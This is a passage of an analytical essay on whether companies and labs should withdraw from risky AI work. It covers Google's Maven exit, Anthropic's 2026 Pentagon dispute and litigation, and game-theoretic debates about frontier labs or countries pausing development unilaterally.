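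The petitioners cited Google's values and reputation and did not claim that the software was unreliable. Their motive was therefore more ethical than safety-related in the narrow sense, and management was mainly giving way to its staff. The motive for withdrawing doesn't change how to estimate who will take over the work.

Google could have guessed that p was close to 1, since other technology giants had also wanted the contract. Early in 2019 its head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that another technology company, which he didn't name, would take over the work. Google worked with the Pentagon on the handover. Walker wrote that the new company would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud servers and that Google's ethics reviewers had approved this. Google therefore stopped supplying the image recognition but went on renting out computers for the same programme.

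That December, The Next Web repeated a Business Insider report that Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, was building AI for Maven to analyse drone video. Carnevale writes in *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* that Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry later found contracts suggesting that Microsoft and Amazon had also stepped in.

A critic can therefore say that the withdrawal merely passed the work to companies with fewer qualms. Palantir's founder, Peter Thiel, had publicly accused Google of a "seemingly treasonous" preference for the Chinese military over the American one (the project he meant was actually a censored search engine). His company was unlikely to leave Maven over ethics. But a company willing to do the work won't necessarily do it carelessly. The contracts don't show how often the software mistook a farm vehicle for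 a military one, and I don't think anyone outside the programme can say whether R was higher or lower than S.

The case in favour rests on what Google did outside Maven. After the protest, it published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the affair also left the company wary of defence work in general. In the arithmetic, L was negative, because giving up one small contract changed, for more than six years, what a very large company was willing to do. However, the pledge bound only Google, which dropped it in February 2025.

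By spring 2026, Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees, and later about 1,000, signed an open letter against the deal, compared with thousands in 2018. This time management didn't give way, and told staff that Google "proudly" works with the military. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

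By winning in 2018, Google's staff may have lost some of their leverage for the second protest. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had learned from the affair to crack down on internal communication. It shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. A DeepMind researcher said that many colleagues hadn't even heard about the new contract. But layoffs across the industry had also made employees easier to ignore, and Google's managers could now point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

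### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was the exception. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists as undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

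In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

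Safety is a more convincing motive here than at Google, because Amodei's argument was based partly on how the model behaved in testing. Semafor traces the dispute to politics, starting in 2025 when Anthropic lobbied against a provision that would have overridden state AI laws. That may explain why the administration reacted so harshly, but not why Anthropic set the two limits, which had been in the military terms all along.

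On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and everyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, he might force it to provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply essential goods. Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the same company as both dangerous and essential.

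Amodei refused on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that the United States had never before given an American company this designation. Within hours, OpenAI had a deal to put its own models on the Pentagon's classified network.

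### What the successors agreed to

Anthropic could no longer keep its old contract. To stay, it would have had to sign for all lawful uses, so S is the harm from Claude without the two limits. The gap between S and R is therefore much smaller than it looks if you compare OpenAI's terms with the old contract.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI's agreement contained the same two limits, although it also allowed "any lawful purpose". Kahn suggested that the contract might only restate existing law and policy. OpenAI claimed that its protections went further than Anthropic's. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. It also listed a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems. If those claims are accurate, OpenAI can see more of what the military does with its models than Anthropic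 could.

On weapons, however, Altman promised only "human responsibility for the use of force". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) noted that this is close to existing Pentagon policy and stops short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons. Duffy pointed out in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI can enforce the contract only by terminating it, and the government had just punished Anthropic for being willing to walk away.

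Google's later deal looks weaker still. Its contract describes the models as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Google must also adjust its safety filters if the government asks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee something about certain kinds of domestic surveillance, though outsiders have seen less of it than of Google's.

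| Company | Permitted use | The two limits | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before 2026 | Many military uses, with exceptions | Prohibited | The contract alone |
| OpenAI | Any lawful purpose | In the agreement, according to Altman | Its own safeguards, cleared staff and the right to terminate |
| Google | Any lawful purpose | "Not intended for" these uses | Apparently none |

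How much this matters depends on whether the law already forbids what Anthropic feared. A column in Semafor called the company's predicament "a self-inflicted wound", arguing that the Pentagon can't legally conduct domestic surveillance and that Anthropic could have built its limits into the model. But the legal experts in Nolan's article said the government can lawfully carry out mass surveillance today by buying commercial data about Americans and analysing it with AI. On that view, "any lawful purpose" permits one of the two things Anthropic refused to allow.

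The pessimistic reading of the case is fairly strong because the work went ahead, and the companies now doing it accepted the phrase that Anthropic had rejected. By May, several companies had lined up to do the work. A Google DeepMind researcher worried that such contracts would make it harder to tighten the terms later for more capable systems.

On an optimistic reading, Anthropic's refusal forced its successors to offer limits of their own. OpenAI's change of position is some evidence for this. Semafor reported that OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil and was comfortable without contractual restrictions because its models had safeguards. Two days after Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI publicly listed three limits. Many of its employees had signed a letter backing Amodei's position. The deal still led to customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation, and Altman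 apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Probably none of this would have happened if Anthropic had quietly signed.

But the pressure didn't last. Google agreed to weaker terms about two months later and attracted less criticism, even from its own staff. The refusal probably reduced R much more for the first successor than for the next one.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

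If the replacement was nearly certain and its terms were close to those Anthropic would have had to sign, the decision depends mostly on L. The lost contract was small. Kahn compared its $200 million value with expected revenue of at least $18 billion for the year. Hegseth's ban on dealings with military contractors was far more dangerous, because many of Anthropic's commercial customers also sell to the Pentagon. According to evidence the government did not rebut, reinstating the measures could have cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

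Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March, Judge Lin blocked the measures challenged in the California case, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. The evidence included an email that a senior Pentagon official sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, in which he wrote that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

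The federal appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the other designation. It weighed what it called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" against its reluctance to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law covered a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly.

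Supporters of the Pentagon make a similar argument to the majority's. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected to a supplier of essential military software keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure what they will be able to do. This concern is reasonable for a supplier that can switch its product off, but weaker for Anthropic, which could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon was running it.

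On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the petition was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory wouldn't bring the work back, because Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its suppliers and end its contracts lawfully. The courts can therefore reduce L by limiting the punishment, but they can't change p.

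The Pentagon took longer to replace Claude than it had planned. The original target was the end of August (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*), but in September officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools by 5 October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Maven was one of the systems that had to switch models. Palantir's version of it had been using Claude to sort and analyse intelligence, eight years after Google's staff rebelled over the project. Stone (2026, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*) reported in April that generals were calling small defence start-ups, and 정 reports that the Pentagon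 had meanwhile expanded its work with OpenAI, xAI and Google.

Despite these losses, Anthropic kept a good deal of influence over the rest of the government because agencies wanted Mythos, a model it announced in April and offered for defensive cybersecurity. Within days of the announcement, Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June agencies were asking for access while the White House gave them no guidance. The designation still hindered agencies' access, and later that month parts of the National Security Agency lost access to a newer version, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

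The company also gained allies who filed briefs supporting it in Washington, including 149 former judges, retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, a group of Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Big defence contractors and investors had more power over the Pentagon but said almost nothing in the first days, for which Duffy criticised them. Support from people who can't withhold anything the Pentagon needs has some value in court and with the public, but it didn't save the contract.

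Some of the harm may fall on other companies. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had backed Anthropic, warns that the September ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If the ruling stands, the next company to consider a refusal will have to assume a larger L than Anthropic did.

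Nobody has shown that Anthropic's refusal backfired, meaning that it left the risk higher than if an unrestricted Claude had done the same jobs. Anthropic lost its leverage over classified military work but kept some over the rest of the government. Its successors accepted looser terms on paper, though OpenAI may have better means of noticing misuse. It is about as hard to show that the refusal made military AI safer, because that depends on how the Pentagon uses these models on networks that outsiders can't inspect.

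### Estimating the numbers before refusing

A company can learn a lot about p from the customer. Hegseth told Anthropic three days before the deadline that he had other vendors, and xAI also struck a deal for classified work. How long the switch will take is harder to estimate. A defence official had told Axios that removing Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass". It was one of the few advanced models available for classified operations, so Anthropic was difficult to replace for several months.

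Anthropic chose not to exploit this. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a handover, which meant the work would continue without a gap. In terms of the arithmetic, he gave up the benefit of a low N. But the United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of the designation, and Duffy reports that American forces were using Anthropic's tools. Withdrawing Claude then could have endangered people, and would have given the Pentagon real evidence for its claim that the company was a hostile supplier. Google also cooperated with its successor. An intervener that wants to be trusted later will usually have to do the same, and should then set p close to 1.

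The terms that competitors have already signed are better evidence for R than their public statements. Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI had accepted all lawful uses on GenAI.mil before the dispute reached its peak. The company should also write down the terms it would have to accept if it stayed, since those determine S. It should consider the second successor as well as the first, because the second may get easier terms once the public has lost interest.

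L depends on what else the customer can do to the company. Google gave up a $9 million contract and faced nothing like a supply chain designation. Anthropic knew before it refused that its customer could threaten its other sales. A supplier in that position can have lawyers ready to challenge the punishment on the first day and ask its largest customers beforehand whether they would keep buying. It can also publish the exact clause it wants, so that outsiders can check every successor's contract against it.

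## Deciding whether to stop alone in a race

Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's terms but kept building its models. Stopping development is a harder decision for a frontier lab, because its rivals are already doing the same work and would almost certainly displace it without needing to win a contract first. The lab has to judge whether the world is safer if it falls behind or stays in front. In the autumn of 2026, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone disagreed sharply about the answer.

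### Three labs and one prize

The economist Li Gan (2026) modelled the decision numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has a stock of compute (chips, data centres and electricity) and decides once what share of it to use for making its models more capable. Safety research always gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers.

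A lab that spends 50% of its resources on capability research finishes in 18 months. Halving that share delays the finish only to 22.1 months, because compute doubles every six months and the slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches the later stages.

During the race, any lab's AI may cause a catastrophe or escape control, and a catastrophe at one lab destroys the value of all three. The danger grows with capability, and comes partly from using a powerful model and partly from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces the danger of every later model, and a year of it at the normal rate cuts that danger to about 36% of what it would have been.

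If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab without the prize is worth 1 and the prize adds 3. Early arrival improves a lab's odds, according to the formula

chance of the prize = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the labs)

where T is the month in which a lab finishes and κ, the contest sensitivity, is 0.075 a month. Three level labs each have a 33% chance. Now suppose one of them falls 12 months behind the other two. Only the differences in dates matter, so each rival can count as 1, and the late lab counts as e^(−0.075 × 12), which is 0.41. Its chance is 0.41 ÷ 2.41, or about 17%. Each rival's chance rises to about 42%.

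So a year's delay halves the lab's chance of the prize, but the lab's expected value falls only from 2 to about 1.5, because the lab is still worth something without the prize.

### The price of one more month

Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce risk before a lab will accept it. Risk is measured as cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is P = 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to an H of about 1.39. The required reduction is called the hurdle. A 1% hurdle means the extra month must lower H by 0.01.

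Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so nobody's odds change. The only cost is getting the money a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25%.

A lab that slows down alone pays the same 0.25%, and its worse odds of winning cost it another 2.5% of its expected value. That makes 2.75%. But its own work accounts for only a third of the danger, so it gets only a third of the safety that a delay by everyone would bring. The month therefore has to be three times as valuable before the lab accepts it, and the hurdle comes to 8.25%, or 8.3% in Gan's rounding. The general formula is

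racing hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain (a half here).

At racing speed, a month's delay worth 8.3% would lower the risk from 75% to about 73% if all three labs accepted it. Under a common rule, the labs would readily accept that month because the threshold is 33 times lower. They would keep accepting further months of delay until they had almost stopped capability research.

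| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The last row is probably the most useful, since it's hard to imagine three companies agreeing to almost six years of near standstill. A shared one-year delay removes 28 percentage points of risk, about two fifths of what the full 51-month delay removes.

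The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, so the results are not a forecast. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research and chose the contest sensitivity to produce that share, so the model can't be evidence that labs race this hard.

The benefit of delay is also largely an assumption. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is another judgment from the same worked example. If labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only lengthen their exposure to dangerous models, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

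If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7% and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, below the minimum of about 11.8% that Gan needs to fit the model to labs racing at 50%. For someone who trusts the surveys, the paper's mechanism is therefore useful but its numbers are not.

### What one lab gets by slowing down

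Gan then holds one lab to a lower research share and lets the other two respond. The table adds the restrained lab's finishing date and its chance of winning the prize, both calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Restrained lab's research share | When it finishes | Its chance of the prize | Rivals' research share | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if all three do the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
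| 50% (no restraint) | Month 18 | 33% | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | Month 28 | 19% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | Month 33 | 14% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | Month 69 | 1% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

In each case the lone lab achieves 27 to 30% of the reduction that a common rule would bring, so Gan is right that one lab's restraint achieves much less. But cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points is a great deal for one company to achieve, even if it has to give up nearly all hope of the prize.

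When a competitor drops out of contention, its rivals may slow down or speed up. Their odds of winning improve, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But they are also closer to an even race with each other, where a month's head start changes the odds most, and that is a reason to hurry. For small changes from a level race among N labs, rivals slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times the value of a lab without it, and speed up if it is less. With three labs the threshold is 3, the ratio in Gan's example, so a slight slowdown there gets no response. Larger cuts make the rivals slow down, as the table shows. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With four it is 8, so the prize has to be much bigger for rivals to slow down.

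A lab may lose little by slowing down. If it cuts research to 5%, its chance of surviving rises from 25% to 35%, while its expected value if it survives falls from 2 to about 1.4. The product is roughly 0.5 in both cases, and the extra months of waiting leave the lab a few per cent worse off. Gan's model assumes that labs care only about their own stakes. A board that also gave some weight to the other eight billion people would choose to slow down.

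The lab loses leverage, but the risk falls, so this isn't backfire. But Gan's three labs are equally careful, so it makes no difference to safety which of them wins. That leaves open what happens when one lab is much more careful than the others and falls behind.

### The case against stopping alone

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made that argument in an October 2026 post, *Against SURA*. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to him, its supporters say that companies that take the dangers seriously must stop and countries that take them seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI, even if both expect the race to continue without them. Supporters also say employees should quit, which raises separate questions about what one person can do from inside a company.

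Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His Plan C covers everything people might do if there isn't one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sets out the argument at length before attacking it. In outline:

1. A global pause is the best outcome, but it probably won't happen.
2. Without one, humanity's chances depend heavily on careful companies being in the lead.
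3. A careful company that stops alone gives that lead away.

Stopping alone therefore relies entirely on the pause. Alexander adds that stopping alone makes the pause less likely, and that it makes sense only under certain assumptions, such as that making AI safe is nearly hopeless under race conditions, or that joining the race is simply evil.

#### A global pause may fail

Mowshowitz accepts this premise and calls it Alexander's strongest point, but disagrees about what follows from it. He agrees that the world as a whole should both work for a pause and prepare in case it fails, but thinks any one person or group can reasonably concentrate on the pause and leave the preparation to others.

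This division of labour works well for campaigners, since there are thousands of them and one more or less hardly affects the fallback. It works less well for frontier labs because there are only a handful, and in Gan's model a lab that stops is a third of the industry. A company that stops can't assume that another careful lab will lead in its place.

#### The fallback needs careful companies in front

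The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that companies can reduce the danger by spending more on monitoring during training, or by waiting when something looks risky. Both take time and money, which a company can spare only if it is ahead of its competitors and has some market power. If the leaders paused now, in his view, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

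Decker also thinks AI will have no realistic way of killing everyone for at least three years. If so, both pausing and being in front are less urgent today, since the time to use a lead is a long way off.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) to the whole idea of good companies winning. As he describes Plan C, careful companies race and widen their lead, then agree among themselves to pause just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They put all their effort into making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the openly nationalist argument for racing, that "we" are the good guys and must get there first. He blames this thinking on a shift among Bay Area AI thinkers from large coalitions to small ones.

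Buterin judges a strategy by whether it works better for good people than for bad ones. Honest debate passes this test because it is easier to win with the truth, but racing fails because a reckless company can give itself the same reasons for having to win as a careful one. This is a serious problem for outsiders, who have to decide which of several companies that call themselves careful to believe. The argument is weaker for a lab that has good evidence that its rivals are worse, though Buterin might answer that everyone in a race believes they have such evidence.

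Alexander replied that he does favour the large coalition. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, which he admits might fail. He rejects pressing the better side to surrender if the bargaining breaks down. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons that nobody asks Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, and that a country that dislikes nuclear weapons shouldn't disarm while its enemies keep theirs.

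In one of Pace's other examples, a drug cartel is arming itself to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia arms itself to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government breaks up the cartel's plot, should it reward the militia or arrest it too?

Pace's version, unlike Alexander's, captures the fact that the well-meaning party's own work adds to the danger. Ukraine's army doesn't risk ending the world by defending Kyiv. But Pace's government can arrest both groups, and a government with that much power over AI could impose Plan A, which Alexander would welcome. They disagree about what the militia should do when there is no such government. Pace's last comparison is closer to that situation. His own safety company starts building a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than the competition, and he has to decide whether to stay.

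Gan's results give Pace's side some support. Adding a lab makes the others race harder, because they have one more competitor for the prize. The risk is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A company that joins the race to win it carefully also adds a racer. However, these figures compare whole industries of identical labs, and don't show what happens when one lab leaves partway through the race.

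A company may also have a lead that is too short to use. Mowshowitz says he respects people who think alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) is close to hopeless under Plan C, although he isn't fully convinced. If they are right, a careful company that arrives first with a three-month lead will be the one that causes the catastrophe. That depends on how much the company can do in three months, which can be roughly estimated with Gan's formulas, as shown below.

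#### Stopping alone gives the lead away

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral halt, and says Alexander admits this deep in his post. Irving proposes a conditional pause, in which a lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability research. The lab moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody follows.

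A lab that pauses alone defines the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects. This is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors, and the lab can adjust the definition later to fit what other companies and governments do.

In Gan's model, a lab's compute keeps growing while its research is paused, and its research capacity doubles every year, so a pause delays the lab least in the first months. A three-month pause at the very start delays the lab by only about 1.1 months and lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%. The same pause in month 15 delays it by about 2.6 months and lowers its chance to 29%. If that's roughly right, a lab that tries an early conditional pause loses little if nobody follows.

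A company that stops training gives up little only if its compute keeps growing. Investors have to keep paying for data centres at a company that has announced it isn't training anything, and researchers have to stay rather than move to a lab that is. Irving's plan to keep staff busy on products helps with both, since the company can still earn money and its people still have jobs. Nobody has tried this at a frontier lab, so it's hard to know how patient either group would be.

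Irving also disputes the game theory behind conditional promises to pause. Irving argues that keeping a promise like "we'll pause if you do" requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and why, which companies rarely do. Such a promise may look easier to obtain than an outright pause, because it requires nothing of the company until others act, but a company can at least decide to stop on its own.

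This is a good point, but it applies to his own plan too. The paused lab must eventually decide whether anyone has followed. If one rival announces a "partial" pause and another says it is considering its options, the lab has to judge similarly ambiguous evidence, now with investors pressing for a particular answer. It will probably need to write down beforehand what counts as following.

Mowshowitz replies that the effect depends on the degree of restraint. He agrees that the fallback, Plan C, would suffer if every careful company followed SURA completely, but he says nobody is choosing between that and no restraint at all. He thinks a bit more restraint, or a few more people raising the alarm, could help or hurt Plan C, and he expects reasonable versions to help on balance.

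Gan's figures fit this fairly well. A lab that cuts research to 10% finishes about ten months late and lowers the risk by 7 percentage points. Cutting to 0.06% lowers the risk by 18 points, but delays the lab by 51 months and ends its chance of leading. The first part of the slowdown therefore reduces risk much more per month of delay than the rest. But ten months may be more than a lab's entire lead, and the model leaves out any benefit from having a careful lab win.

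### When the one that stops is a country

Alexander's argument needs little change to apply to countries, and it is an old objection to one country stopping alone. After public figures called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when stopping would serve a country's own interests. In their model, two states, a front-runner and a laggard, each choose whether to race or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and an uncontrolled superintelligence means a loss of C, which can be much larger than 1 because the superintelligence may destroy the winner too.

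Suppose that C is 10 and the winner takes everything, so a safe loss is worth 0. Even a state that was certain to finish first would get 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 from racing alone. It would do better to lose. But if the rival is racing anyway, pausing no longer avoids the catastrophe, so the calculation changes. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations:

- Both states pause, because each fears catastrophe more than it wants to win.
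- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more. This is likeliest when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they could trust the other to, so the outcome depends on diplomacy.
- The front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

The fourth, called Subversion, is Alexander's worry applied to countries. The country ahead has good reason to pause, since it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win even at a slower pace. The country behind sees a small chance of overtaking and isn't worried enough about the risk to give up that chance. A large lead therefore makes stopping a reasonable choice for the country ahead, but doesn't persuade the country behind to stop as well.

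The laggard would change its mind if it came to believe that losing control would be worse, so awareness is the more important half of SURA here. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising. Their evidence includes open letters by leading scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is weak evidence of what officials in Beijing believe. Two of the seven authors also list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the October 2025 call for a ban.

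The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a broader account of when restraint helps. He works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He starts from the premise that safety work takes time. At each stage, developers have to learn enough to build the next generation of AI safely, and they will fail if they don't have enough time. Time still matters when AI does most of the safety research. Carlsmith complains that people who oppose all restraint, but admit that some futures require it, are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those futures.

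Restraint helps when the next step would be too dangerous with today's methods and people use the delay to improve them. Carlsmith wants societies to build the ability to slow down before they are sure they'll need it. He is more hopeful about regulation inside a country than about international agreements, though not very hopeful about either. One difficulty is that governments can monitor large stocks of chips much more easily than research into better algorithms. As algorithms improve, whatever compute escapes the restrictions becomes more powerful.

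He also lists ways restraint can do harm. International schemes may concentrate power in whoever runs them. A country that holds back unwisely may lose ground to authoritarian regimes. Clumsy restrictions may provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress may also build up behind a pause and then arrive faster than society can adapt, which people in the field call an overhang.

Gan's model shows how an overhang could happen at a single lab. If the lab paused for the first 12 months while its compute kept growing, it would then go from automated engineer to superhuman scientist in about 11 months instead of 18. It would know more about safety by then, so it might still be better off, but everyone outside the lab would have less time to react to each step.

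### Four things to find out first

A lab needs to know how long its lead is before it can decide whether to keep it. Near the end of Gan's takeoff period, progress through the second half of the capability scale takes only about three months, so a lab three months behind the leader would be only halfway up the scale when the leader finished. The leader would have a large advantage in capability but only three months to use it.

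The next table estimates how much danger would remain at each later stage if the leader stopped capability research and spent its lead time on safety, as a percentage of what the danger would otherwise have been. In the last column, the lab moves all its capability compute into safety research, which raises safety's share from 5% to 55%. Those figures are especially rough because they extend Gan's formula well beyond the 25% that the paper tests.

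| Lead spent on safety | Normal safety effort | All research compute moved to safety |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 77% | 57% |
| 6 months | 60% | 33% |
| 12 months | 36% | 11% |

On these numbers, three months at normal effort removes less than a quarter of the danger, so people who think a short lead is useless are close to right about a lab that carries on as usual. A lab that moves everything to safety gets nearly twice as much from the same three months, and a year would make an enormous difference. Both columns somewhat overstate the benefit, because a model that already exists can still cause harm during the wait. They also cover only the danger from the leader's own AI. The labs behind it are still developing theirs, and Plan C works only if the leader's safe AI can protect against those systems or the other labs adopt the leader's methods.

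The second unknown is how rivals will respond. Gan's boundary roughly indicates their incentives, but real rivals also answer to investors and governments, and some of their staff may want to stop too. A lab can learn something by asking rivals and by looking at how they acted when someone else delayed a release. If it expects no response, the table in which one lab slows down alone still applies reasonably well, though its risk figures will be slightly too low.

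It also matters whether the halt can be undone. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk of society stopping AI and then failing to restart for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks the opposite, because rapid progress depends on heavy investment, investors are easily scared off, and funding will be hard to restart once it stops.

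Grace and wolajacy are both discussing a halt by the whole field. Grace seems more likely to be right over decades, while wolajacy has a point about the next few years. But if a single company stops, the rest of the field carries on, and the company may have lost its place by the time it wants to return. wolajacy's argument also weakens the case that stopping alone is futile. If markets are that nervous, a leading lab's announcement that it considers further training too dangerous might scare its rivals' investors too and force those rivals to slow down.

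Finally, the company has to be honest about what it would have done with its lead. Alexander assumes that a careful company will one day stop and use its lead to work on safety. Outsiders can look for signs of this, such as a stated point at which the company will stop training, compute set aside for safety work, or a past occasion when it made a real sacrifice by holding back a model. A company with none of these will most likely use its lead to release its next product sooner, so it gives up very little safety by stopping now.

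## Building a coalition before a moratorium

In Gan's model of the AI race, labs are far more willing to delay under a common rule than alone. A cautious lab should therefore try to get everyone to stop together, but a single party can break such an agreement.

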